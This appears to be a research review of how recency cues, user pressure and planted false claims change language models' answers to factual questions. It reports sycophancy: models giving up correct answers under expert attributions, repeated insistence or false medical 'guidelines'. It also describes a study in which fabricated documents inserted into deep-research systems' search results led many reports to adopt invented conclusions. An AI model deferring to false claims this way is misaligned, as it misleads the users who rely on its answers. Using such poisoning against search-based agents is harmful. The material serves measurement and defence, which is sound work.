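# How references to recent information in prompts change the accuracy of language models on factual questions

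## What counts as a reference to recent information, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers factual questions using what it learned from its training text and what the prompt contains. Training stops at some date, so people and software routinely add newer information to the prompt. A chat application inserts today's date, a search tool pastes in news articles, or a user types that the rules changed last month. These additions can help a model give the current answer, but they can also lead it to change an answer that was right. Researchers study both effects by asking models the same questions with and without the addition and counting the answers that change.

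Take the number of countries in NATO. It stood at 30 from March 2020, rose to 31 when Finland joined in April 2023, and to 32 when Sweden joined in March 2024. Here is one question about it, put four ways:

- Neutral prompt: "How many countries are members of NATO?"
- Date cue: "As of May 2023, how many countries are members of NATO?"
- Recency-labelled claim: "A recent update says NATO has 33 members. How many countries are members of NATO?"
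- Dated passages: the same question after two short texts, one from June 2020 that gives 30 members and one from April 2024 that gives 32.

Every prompt except the neutral one contains a recency cue, which is any wording or metadata that presents information as new, current or up to date. The neutral prompt doesn't specify a time, and models do not reliably answer it for the latest year they have data for. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models on 18 recurring facts, with three phrasings of each. Some answers were current as of the models' training, some were real but older, and some were made up.

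A date cue gives a date without stating the answer. If the question is how many members NATO has, "As of May 2023" sets the time the question is about, so the right answer is 31, even though 32 is the more recent figure. "Today is 7 October 2026" gives the current date instead. A model could reasonably infer from it how long ago its training ended, and therefore that its NATO figure may be out of date, but not what the new figure is. Neither cue is a reason to change an answer about the number of sides on a hexagon.

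A recency-labelled claim names an answer and presents it as new. If it gives no source or reason, its reliability is unknown. It still deserves some weight when the fact could have changed. For example, NATO has admitted new members before, and a model trained two years ago can't rule out that it has done so again. A "recent update" about hexagons deserves no weight, because their geometry can't change.

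Dated passages provide more information, since each is a text with a publication, revision or collection date. For a fact that changes, the later of two texts is more likely to be correct if both are trustworthy and about the same thing. But a text's date can differ from the date of what it describes. An article published in 2026 can report how many members NATO had in 2020. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) deliberately separates the two in its prompts. In one arrangement, a report about 08:00 comes later in the prompt than a trusted record from 10:00, even though its information is older.

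### Stored knowledge and where it ends

Stored knowledge is what a model can answer from training alone. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without passages in the prompt or a search tool. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, though it is often not a sharp boundary.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. They then fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that has a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began in October 2025 and ended in June 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.0% to 27.2% in a single month, though its accuracy was never far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The measured end of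 a model's knowledge can also differ from its official cutoff. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, but the model's curve reached its low plateau in June. The questions cover only financial facts, and a model's knowledge of other subjects may end in a different month.

Part of the confusion is over what the official cutoff date means. The developer documentation for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists the end of the training data separately. Both dates fall in June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but Li and colleagues note that they are five months apart for Haiku 4.5. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it covered. Asking a model for its cutoff is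 not a reliable alternative. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while the company gave January 2025 and the benchmark's test questions pointed to breaks in the model's knowledge in February 2023 and December 2024.

*Dated Data* (2024) traced some of these mismatches to the training text. The text in large web crawls does not match the dates on the crawls, and attempts to remove duplicate documents run into complications. A model with an official cutoff in 2023 may therefore answer from the tax code as it stood in 2022. Because the official cutoff is an unreliable guide to what a model has stored, experimenters need to test its knowledge question by question.

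How much a recency cue should matter depends on whether the fact is stable or changing, where a changing fact is one whose answer can be replaced by a newer one. *FreshLLMs* (2023) includes never-changing questions, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for, and divides changing ones by how quickly their answers change. Slow-changing answers, such as the number of vehicle models Tesla offers, typically change over several years. Fast-changing ones typically change within a year or less, as with the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a board-game prize.

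A test set needs both changed and unchanged facts, because a model can make two kinds of error. Over-updating means giving up an answer that is still correct because something is presented as new. Under-updating means keeping an outdated answer although the prompt gives good reason to change it. A model that accepts every update would get a perfect score on a test made only of changed facts. *Carpe Diem* (2023) therefore scored unchanged, new and edited facts separately. *ViAdminShift* (2026) has a closer control. It pairs administrative units changed by Vietnam's 2025 reform with units that the same reform left untouched. The untouched units test for over-updating much better than a fact like the number of sides of a hexagon, because they could easily have changed too.

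### Newer in time, or later in the prompt

In this literature, "recency" can also refer to position in the prompt. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a recency effect is a tendency to favour material near the end of the prompt, and a primacy effect is a tendency to favour material near the beginning. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use "recency bias" in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* to mean a preference for newer publication dates, which they tested by putting artificial dates in front of unchanged passages. If an experimenter lists documents from oldest to newest, the newest is also the last, so a model that answers from it may be responding to its date or its position.

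Position in the prompt has to stay constant or vary independently of time. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) varies it independently, placing the more recent source first in some prompts and the less recent first in others. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports a rerun that moved the same bundle of cues to the last user turn, because a difference in position had affected an earlier comparison. Evidence from *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) suggests that a cue's position matters more than its phrasing, although this evidence comes from only 51 templates.

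The fullest separation is in Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, who showed a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, two short documents that recommended different words, for instance "Agile" and "Waterfall". One document was the older "Official Guideline", the other the newer "Team Update". Fitch ran each pair of words through four prompts, swapping which document came first and which word the newer document recommended. Let e be the model's preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile" on a logarithmic scale of odds:

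| Prompt | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | older, Agile | newer, Waterfall |
| e₂ | newer, Waterfall | older, Agile |
| e₃ | older, Waterfall | newer, Agile |
| e₄ | newer, Agile | older, Waterfall |

"Waterfall" is the newer recommendation in e₁ and e₂, so (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4 isolates the effect of the framing. It comes last in e₁ and e₄, so (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4 isolates the effect of position. Any bias toward the word itself raises all four values equally and cancels out of both expressions.

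In the condition that Fitch considers cleanest, the framing effect was 1.054 and the position effect was −0.265. Doubling these to get the full difference between the two arrangements gives odds of roughly 8 to 1 for framing and 1.7 to 1 for position. The minus sign means that position shifted answers towards the first document, the reverse of a positional recency effect. The size of the position effect varied about fivefold with the wording of the prompts, so no single figure applies across prompts. The experiment covers one small model and 13 pairs of words. Because the newer document was also the informal one and the older document the official one, the framing figure mixes the effect of time with that of authority.

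### Pairs of prompts

Most experiments on cues use a paired design, in which the same model answers the same question twice, once with the neutral prompt and once with the cue, and nothing else differs. Much of the method comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's mistaken view. The numbers from that research in the following paragraphs concern users' suggestions, not recency, and are included to illustrate how such effects are measured.

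*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) makes a strict comparison between two prompts that differ by exactly one line, such as "I think the answer is B". The wrong option in that line stays the same for every wording and every model. The paper also tests the line "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about which answer is correct. The resulting shift towards B was 50% to 100% as large as when the prompt attributed that answer to a professor. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when a user objected to a model's answer. Naming an alternative in the objection raised the share of replies that matched that alternative by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

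A date cue and a claim labelled as recent should be treated separately, because only the claim states an answer. Comparing "A recent update says NATO has 33 members" with the neutral prompt mixes the effect of the word "recent" with the effect of the claim itself. Separating them requires another prompt that makes the same claim without describing it as new.

Adding any sentence to a prompt might change the answer slightly, whatever the sentence says, so a good design includes a filler, a sentence of similar length that is irrelevant to the question. Gupta and colleagues used "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." If a model's answers change as much after the filler as after the cue, the cue's content doesn't explain the change.

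The main measure for a claim that names a wrong answer is the switch rate, which follows the formula that Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, devised for claims attributed to experts and other sources:

switch rate = N(right without the cue, named wrong answer with it) ÷ N(right without the cue)

N stands for a number of questions, and both counts leave out replies to the cued prompt that contain no usable answer. An example shows how the switch rate differs from similar measures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right under the neutral prompt. With the cue, it changes 22 of those 80 answers to the wrong answer that the cue names and 2 to some other wrong answer. It also corrects 4 of its 20 wrong answers, which leaves 80 − 24 + 4 = 60 right.

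| Measure (invented numbers) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 80% to 60% | −20 points |
| Switch rate | 22 ÷ 80 | 27.5% |
| Loss of any correct answer | 24 ÷ 80 | 30% |
| Gain among wrong answers | 4 ÷ 20 | 20% |

The change in accuracy is a net figure, so a cue that spoiled 20 correct answers and corrected 20 wrong ones would leave it at zero. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the two directions separately. In their data, moving a formatting instruction to an earlier turn cut one model's harmful changes from 54.7% to 42.8% but barely affected the helpful ones. The loss rate counts every abandoned answer, including those replaced by an answer the cue never pointed to. The switch rate counts only changes to the answer the cue pointed to, which ties them to the cue's content. It still has to be compared with the switch rate for the filler sentence. If the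 filler sent 3 of the same 80 answers to the same wrong option, 3.75 points of the 27.5 would be ordinary variation.

A date cue doesn't contain an answer, so it has no switch rate, and its effect has to be measured by the loss and gain rates. The date in an "as of" cue may also change which answer is right. For example, scoring the May 2023 question against an answer of 32 would count a correct reply as a loss.

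Switch rates from different experiments are hard to compare, partly because researchers choose the wrong answer differently. Yao and colleagues drew it at random. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, had another model pick the most plausible wrong option, which presumably makes a switch more likely. A switch is also not always a fault, because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, a changed prompt may contain valid evidence, which can make switching rational even when the new answer is wrong.

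### Right answers that were never known

Some of the 80 correct answers may be luck. With four options per question, a model that could reliably answer 73 questions and picked at random on the other 27 would be expected to get about 7 of those 27 right, for a total of about 80. If a cue changes one of those 7 correct answers, the lower score doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge.

Models favor their correct answers to very different degrees, and blind guessing is only the extreme case. Yao and colleagues measure this with the lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the answer the cue names. They call the amount by which a cue reduces the lead its push. An answer flips to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the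 named one 0.03, so the lead is 3.4. On a second question, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, so the lead is about 0.3. A cue with a push of 1 on both answers overturns only the second.

This affects comparisons between models. Yao and colleagues tested 13 open model versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. The assistants changed their answers to single prompts less often than the raw models, even though the cue pushed them no less. A low switch rate can therefore mean that the cue has little effect on a model, or that the model started with a large lead for its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

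Commercial models do not always provide probabilities, but sampling each prompt repeatedly can partly make up for this. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers to every prompt, with some randomness turned on. If a model changes its answer in a fifth of the draws, its most likely answer is still the original one, so a test that records only the most likely answer would report no changes. Repeating the neutral prompt in the same way shows which of the 80 correct answers come back every time, and there is a stronger case for counting those as stored knowledge.

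## How often do models give up a correct answer for a wrong one presented as new?

No published experiment appears to have measured this directly. A direct test would compare a claim such as "A recent study says X" or "An updated guideline says X" with the same claim without the word "recent" or "updated". Researchers have instead tested similar cues: wrong answers credited to experts, false medical claims written as guidelines, objections from users, and invented web documents. In tests where the model began with a correct answer, it gave that answer up in about 1% to more than 90% of cases, depending on the model and the cue. These figures don't measure the effect of recency, but they show how often a wrong claim can change a model's answer without being presented as new.

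### Wrong answers credited to an expert

The closest design comes from Ravikiran and Vohra, who devised the formula for the switch rate. They used 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and used it in all the misleading prompts, so that only the sentence recommending it changed. One prompt included "A subject expert chose option X" and another included "Most people who saw this question chose option X". Four models answered 11 versions of each question, for a total of 220,000 replies.

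The expert sentence produced a switch rate of 41.1%, and the majority sentence 12.5%. Both name the same option and both use the verb "chose", so the gap of 28.6 points comes from the description of the source. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Source of the wrong answer (switch rate, %) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject expert | 37.0 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
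| Most people | 12.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| A student | 5.4 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 34.7 |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 27.3 |
| A source that is right 50% of the time | 2.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 28.2 |
| A source that is right 90% of the time | 20.3 | 58.6 | 9.6 | 25.9 |

Gemma almost never followed a source described as 20% accurate, but it followed one described as 90% accurate more than half the time. Qwen followed about a quarter of the suggestions regardless of the stated accuracy. If the word "recent" suggests to models that a source is reliable, they will probably differ as much in their response to it, and a result from one model would be a poor guide to another.

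The same sentence raises accuracy when the expert is right. Accuracy was 49.2% under the neutral prompt, 30.0% when the expert chose the wrong option and 84.9% when the expert chose the correct one. With an irrelevant filler sentence, it was 49.9%. However, Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often models switched from a right answer to the expert's wrong option when given only the filler, so the lowest rates in the table, such as Claude's 1.3%, could be ordinary variation.

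Models switched more often on hard questions. Ravikiran and Vohra called a question easy for a model if the other three models all got it right without a cue, and hard if none of them did. Averaged over the four kinds of source (expert, majority, student and AI assistant), the switch rate on English questions was 6.6% for easy ones and 27.8% for hard ones. In the four Indian languages, the rates were 16.1% and 44.8%. More of the right answers to hard questions are probably lucky guesses. The hard English group is also small, so its 95% interval is wide (13.9% to 41.7%).

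Some of the switches concern facts that no news could change. GPT-5.4 correctly translated "Leo is taller than Cathy" into logical notation under the neutral prompt. It kept its answer when told that another AI assistant had chosen the reversed version, but switched when told that a subject expert had. If the prompt had said "a recent update" instead of "a subject expert", the same switch would be a clear case of over-updating.

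The published uncertainty ranges are wider than 5,000 questions should give. Claude's 37.0% has a 95% interval of 31.1% to 43.3%, which fits about 240 initially correct answers. At its neutral accuracy of 48.0%, Claude would have answered about 2,400 of 5,000 questions correctly. The paper gives no exact counts, so these rates may come from a smaller sample than the total number of replies suggests. The gap between expert and majority is large enough to hold even with the smaller sample.

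The setting is also narrow. The models had to reply with a single letter, with extended reasoning switched off, and could not ask who the expert was. Claude gave no usable answer to 11.0% of the prompts with the four kinds of source. The cue always came directly before the instruction to answer, which may have raised every rate in the table. None of the prompts refers to time.

### False medical claims, with and without a guideline

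Real medical guidelines change, so medicine is a natural place to look for the effect of an "updated guideline". In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. A configuration is a model together with a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Each question had one added sentence, written by another language model, that gave a false reason to choose a particular wrong option.

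Adding a sentence with the false claim lowered mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that models got right without that sentence, 45.4% changed to the false claim (the switch rate) and 6.1% changed to another wrong option. The total loss was 51.5%, which the paper calls attack success.

Each false sentence was framed as a plain statement, as a belief of the patient, or as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure. The table shows the share of correct answers lost under each framing for four of the configurations. The last column is for prompts that contained a true sentence for the correct option and a false one for every wrong option.

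| Right answers lost (%) | Plain statement | Patient's belief | Guideline or other authority | True and false claims together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 55.1 | 6.0 | 47.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 58.2 | 12.1 | 49.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.6 | 13.9 | 94.1 | 8.0 |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 75.4 | 38.0 | 80.9 | 52.0 |
| Mean of all 11 | 65.2 | 18.5 | 69.5 | 18.7 |

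False claims presented as guidelines caused the largest losses on average, at 69.5%. Plain statements with no source reached 65.2%, so the authority added only 4.3 points, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude at medium reasoning it made the false claim less effective. Attributing the claim to a patient lowered the losses. On the exam questions, by contrast, the expert sentence had the largest effect. The content of the claims may explain the difference. "A subject expert chose option X" contains no argument, so the model has only the source to go on, whereas the sentences in MedMisBench assert a medical rule that would settle the question if it were true.

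Each question had only one framing, so differences between framings could partly reflect differences between questions. Zhou and colleagues checked this by rotating the framings over a subset of 600 questions with three models, and the pattern held. However, the categories overlap somewhat. One of the paper's examples of a plain statement begins "Guidelines prefer", which gives it an authority that the category was supposed to exclude.

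MedMisBench has no category for updated guidelines and reports no separate result for them. Its printed examples of authority cite things like a local sepsis protocol or an infection-control procedure, with no date and no claim to be new. A language model wrote the items, so others could still contain such wording.

One result bears indirectly on updates. Models gave up 64.1% of their right answers when given invented exceptions, such as a fake contraindication, and 60.9% when given altered numerical thresholds, compared with 20.9% when given irrelevant details that pointed towards the wrong diagnosis. Real guideline revisions also tend to change exceptions and thresholds, so a false update would often take one of the more effective forms of false claim, even if the word "updated" had no effect.

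When the true and false claims appeared together, models lost far fewer right answers, 18.7% on average. Mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences, because models corrected about as many answers as they lost. This mix of claims is closer to what a search tool returns when some of its results are sound. The experiment can't separate the effect of the true sentence from the effect of the visible disagreement. Some models still lost many right answers, including MedGemma, which lost 52.0%.

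More reasoning did not consistently protect models either. Under a single false claim, it reduced GPT-5.4's losses of correct answers from 39.6% to 36.1% but increased those of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

Some of the changed answers may be defensible. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the items. They judged that the original answer was still the best one after the added sentence in only 84.3% of them, and that the added sentence was clearly false in only 73.0%.

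### Being challenged and being given an answer

If a model says that NATO has 32 members and the user replies that, according to a recent update, it has 33, the reply implies that 32 is wrong and supplies a replacement. "Your information is out of date" only implies that the answer is wrong. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated these two parts of a message, but without any recency wording.

Tran first asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions. It answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then continued each conversation with different messages from the user and counted the answers that changed. The percentages here follow from the paper's counts:

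| User's next message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 (4%) | 0 |
| Agrees and asks again | 8 (7%) | 2 (2%) |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 71 (60%) | 12 (15%) |
| States a wrong answer, without a challenge | 77 (65%) | 1 (1%) |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 30 (25%) | 0 |
| States the right answer, without a challenge | 10 (8%) | 57 (70%) |

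The model gave up almost as many right answers when it was challenged without an alternative as when it was given a wrong answer. The challenge led it to correct only 12 errors, compared with 57 when it was given the right answer. If "your information is out of date" works like this challenge, it would lead models to abandon right answers without producing many current ones. Unlike a bare challenge, the phrase gives a reason for the error, and nobody seems to have tested whether that matters.

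The combined message, which said the answer was wrong and named a wrong replacement, led to the loss of 30 right answers, compared with 71 for the challenge alone and 77 for the wrong answer alone. The effects of the parts of a prompt evidently do not simply add up. It would therefore be unsafe to estimate the effect of "an updated guideline says X" by adding an amount for "updated" to the effect of "a guideline says X".

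Naming an answer still matters when the message is worded differently. Across 27 everyday rewordings, messages that named no answer moved an average of 2.6% of questions from wrong to right, compared with 27.5% for messages that named the right answer. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that merely mentioning an option has an effect.

Models vary widely in how many right answers they lose. When a challenge included a wrong answer, Llama-3-8B lost 56 right answers and Phi-4 lost only 8, out of 200 trivia questions each. Tran tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for current commercial systems.

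Tran also tested four models with a sentence from a web document in place of the user's claim. Among errors that the models repeated when asked again, the best-matching sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76%, while the best-matching sentence without it corrected 2% to 12% under the main scoring method. After reading a sentence without the answer, models that had been right every time were right only 30% to 78% of the time. A search tool that adds a recent article on the right topic could therefore make an answer worse, even if nothing in the article is false.

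### Pressure over several turns

A user who believes that a fact has changed may insist on it. *Knowledge After Collapse* tested this kind of insistence with up to four messages in a row pushing the same false answer: a contradiction, a confident assertion, a repetition and an appeal to authority. A model had to answer a question correctly in two different wordings before the pressure began, which removes many lucky guesses.

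Even so, the small models in the test usually adopted the false answer. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters did so in 95.8% of cases. For the Qwen 3.5 models, the rate was 89.7% at 2 billion parameters, 82.6% at 4 billion and 55.4% at 9 billion. The rate also fell with size on the 78 questions that all three Qwen models had answered correctly in both wordings. These rates cover the whole sequence of messages and cannot be divided among the four kinds of pressure, because the appeal to authority came last and the sequence stopped as soon as a model adopted the false answer.

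Spreading the cues over several turns also raised adoption by 27.3 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with presenting them together at the end. A single-prompt test such as the audit by Ravikiran and Vohra could therefore understate the effect of a user repeatedly saying that something has changed.

A model that gives up a correct answer in conversation may still be able to produce it. The researchers took 46 conversations in which the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had just adopted the false answer, and asked the question again with an instruction to disregard earlier claims. The model answered 16 correctly with the full conversation still in the prompt, and 42 when the earlier conversation was cut to the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The same comparison showed no reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested.

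When models didn't give the correct answer, they often hedged or declined to answer rather than repeat the false claim. Across 126 such conversations with five models, with the full history kept, 68 replies were correct, 36 hedged or declined to answer, 20 endorsed the false answer, and 2 gave a different answer. A user who made a mistaken claim about a recent change may be able to get the original answer back just by starting a new conversation, at least with a model like Llama 3.2.

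### False papers and false news

News articles are the most familiar source of new information, so a preference for new information might show up as a preference for news. An experiment in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check. It tested deep-research systems, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. The researchers invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, generated documents that supported it, and inserted them into the search results of two open systems, each running on three different models.

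Without the false documents, no report reached the invented conclusion. When the search results included one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports presented that conclusion as their own finding, not counting reports that only mentioned it or argued against it. This figure does not show how often models gave up a correct answer, because the reports written without false documents did not necessarily contain the correct conclusion.

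The form of the document made a clear difference, with up to three false documents per task:

| Form of the false document | Reports adopting the false conclusion | Length requested |
|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | 61.0% | 1,200–2,000 words |
| Blog | 53.0% | 700–1,100 words |
| News article | 44.0% | 450–800 words |
| Social media or forum post | 37.5% | 120–300 words |

News trailed papers by 17 points and did worse than blogs in five of the six combinations of system and model. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which the researchers tested separately, produced the same ranking. Looking like news was clearly not enough to make a claim more persuasive than looking like research.

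This is weak evidence against an effect of recency. The forms also differ in length, and the longer forms had higher adoption. A paper had more room for data and detail, which could outweigh any advantage news has from seeming fresh. More importantly, the news articles weren't newer, because the instructions gave every document a publication date within the previous 12 to 36 months, whatever its form. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a news article from this week contradicted a paper from three years ago.

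The prestige of the source had a smaller effect on the open systems. They adopted 61.0% of the conclusions in documents from institutions presented as world-leading, 57.7% from middling ones and 46.2% from obscure ones. This comparison is cleaner than the one between forms because the instructions called for equally good writing at every level of prestige. Gemini Deep Research was far more sensitive to prestige, adopting 54% of the conclusions from the top level and 8% from the bottom.

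The timing of the false documents had the largest effect. Adoption was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared in the middle of the research, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the system wrote its report. This looks like a recency effect based on when the system read the documents, and it is unrelated to their dates. There were also no further searches that could contradict the late documents. A document's position in a list of results hardly mattered, with 66.2% adoption at the front and 64.5% at the back.

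### Separating newness from authority

The phrase "an updated guideline says X" presents information as new, attributes it to an authority, and gives a specific answer. The experiments above show that suggesting a wrong answer, with or without citing an authority, can make models give up a large share of their correct answers without any mention of time.

The 28.6-point gap between experts and majorities cannot be an effect of recency, because neither sentence contains a recency cue. Recency framing also cannot explain the 65.2% of right answers that models lost to plain medical statements. Recency may have contributed to the deep-research results. One of the invented conclusions concerns a feature of a chemistry program supposedly released in 2024 and praised in a 2025 review. A model whose stored knowledge ends earlier can hardly rule out a new release. But the paper, blog, news and post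 versions all supported the same conclusion and carried dates from the same period. Newness could have raised adoption for all of them, and the results don't show how much of the total came from newness and how much from the prestige of the source or the academic form.

Unlike an expert's name, a recency label may also explain how a model's answer about a changing fact could have been right during training and wrong now. Most of the questions in these experiments come from exams and trivia collections, where few answers change, so the results may not predict how models would respond to false updates about facts that do change.

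In Fitch's experiment, the model tended to follow the newer "Team Update" over the "Official Guideline", so newness can perhaps outweigh official status. But the model had no correct answer to give up, because it only had to choose which of two documents' recommendations to follow.

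## What does adding a date to the question do to accuracy?

Adding a date to a question can only change which answer a model draws from its stored knowledge, because the date doesn't supply the answer. It should therefore help most when the model has learned the current answer but doesn't give it without a date, though early evidence suggested otherwise.

In 2023, *Carpe Diem* put phrases like "As of May 2023," in front of questions about unchanged, new and edited facts from Wikipedia. The models were versions of T5-large, a small Google model, most of which the researchers had kept training on each month's changes to Wikipedia. Adding the date lowered accuracy markedly, but the paper shows the results for each kind of fact only in a bar chart, without exact figures. Accuracy was already very low without the date. On the May 2023 questions, models working from stored knowledge gave the exact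 answer to 3.4% to 5.2% of questions about unchanged facts, 4.3% to 4.9% about new facts, and 2.3% to 3.0% about edited facts.

When a question asked for a date, the models tended to reply with the date from the prefix. For example, "As of May 2023, when did Finland join NATO?" might get the answer "May 2023". The researchers had trained the models on 80,000 question-answering examples and seem to have added dates only during testing, so the prefix may just have been unfamiliar. The result is weak evidence about current assistants, whose prompts regularly include dates.

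### Years in questions about the past

Newer models do use a date in the question. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 questions based on the New York Times archive, each ending in a year such as "in 1997?", and changed the year in various ways. When they deleted it, six models gave wrong answers to 40% to 49% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Some of these errors are reasonable, because a question about which team a footballer played for has several right answers without the year.

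The researchers then ran the process in reverse on 1,000 new questions, starting without a year and adding time information step by step:

| Form of the question (% correct) | Command R+ | Gemma 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time given | 30.0 | 20.6 | 27.8 |
| Relative time, such as "17 years ago" | 31.9 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
| Year at the end | 39.2 | 35.7 | 42.2 |
| Year at the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 43.5 |

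Adding a relative time, such as "17 years ago", improved accuracy much less than adding a year. Interpreting a relative time requires the current year, which models often get wrong when the prompt doesn't state it. Moving the year to the front of the question made little difference.

A wrong year lowered accuracy sharply. GPT-4's score fell from 43.1% to 13.3% when the year was off by one. Wallat and colleagues still counted only the original answer as correct, so some of the drop comes from models rightly giving a different answer for a different year. Each of the six models also scored almost the same with one-year and ten-year errors, which is odd enough to suggest a reporting error. Other models' answers barely change with the year. A small Mistral model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but it gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

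These years specify which fact the question is about and don't mark any information as new. The results show that a date can help a model find the right fact, but not whether a date near the present makes it stop using an outdated fact.

### A change that the model already knows about

*ViAdminShift* tests that directly. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and the researchers asked models which province various old wards, the lowest units of local government, belong to. The paper calls a ward an absorbed unit if its province merged into one with a different name, which makes the old answer wrong. Wards in Bình Dương, for example, are now in Ho Chi Minh City. For kept units, the old answer is still right because the reform either left the province alone or gave its name to the merged province.

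Adding a date to the question can only help if the model has learned about the reform, so the researchers first checked which models had. A model passed if it gave the new province for at least half of the absorbed wards when the questions began with "After the 2025 reorganization". Of 67 models, 20 passed. The main measure of outdated answers is the old-only rate, the share of answers that name the old province and not the new one. An answer like "Bình Dương, now part of Ho Chi Minh City" doesn't count as old-only because it names both.

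Without a cue, most of these models answered as if the reform had never happened, and 14 of the 20 named only the new province for at most 11% of absorbed wards. When the question included "As of" and a month after the reform, six models named only the new province every time. The share of answers naming only the old province fell to 19% or less for all but two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%).

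Claude Opus 4.8's measured accuracy depends on how answers are counted. Adding the date cut the share of its answers that named only the old province from 92% to 10%, but only 14% named the new province alone, because most named both and explained the change. A person would find such an answer useful, but software that reads only the first name would still get the old province.

Part of the improvement was unrelated to time. When the question named the old province, adding a filler phrase raised the share of answers that put the new province first from 58% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 65% to 92% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the question left the province out, the filler had almost no effect, while the word "currently" worked about as well as a date for these two models and Claude Fable 5.1.

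Some of the old answers also arguably weren't mistakes. The questions used old ward and district names, so a model could reasonably take them to be about the provinces before the reform. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 seem to have done so, since they usually put the new province first when the question used a ward's new name. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of new ward names that had also existed before the reform.

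### Where the date goes

Most chat applications don't put the date in the question. They put it in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. *ViAdminShift* compared the two positions using 80 absorbed wards and questions that didn't name the old province. The results here are for models with reasoning turned off:

| Date after the reform | Old-only answers |
|---|---|
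| No date | 78–100% |
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for ten of 12 models; 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31% for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Date in an earlier message or a tool result | 69–99% |
| "As of ..." in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Telling a model today's date in the system prompt did little to improve accuracy for most models. They had learned about the reform but still gave the old province, so they clearly didn't adjust their answers enough for the date.

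Putting "as of" in the question lowered the old-only rate for all eight models compared with putting "today is" in the system prompt. The drops ranged from 8 points for Tencent's HY4, which could be chance, to 74 points for GPT-6. When the researchers repeated the test with 300 wards and six of the models, the rate fell for all six, including HY4.

The two cues differ in wording and position, so the researchers also swapped their positions. Moving "today is" into the question raised accuracy for six of the eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Moving "as of" into the system prompt, as an instruction, raised accuracy for only three and lowered it by 12 points for GPT-5.6-Terra. Position therefore seems to matter at least as much as wording. This may be because models treat a date in the question as part of what the user is asking, and a date in the system prompt as background information.

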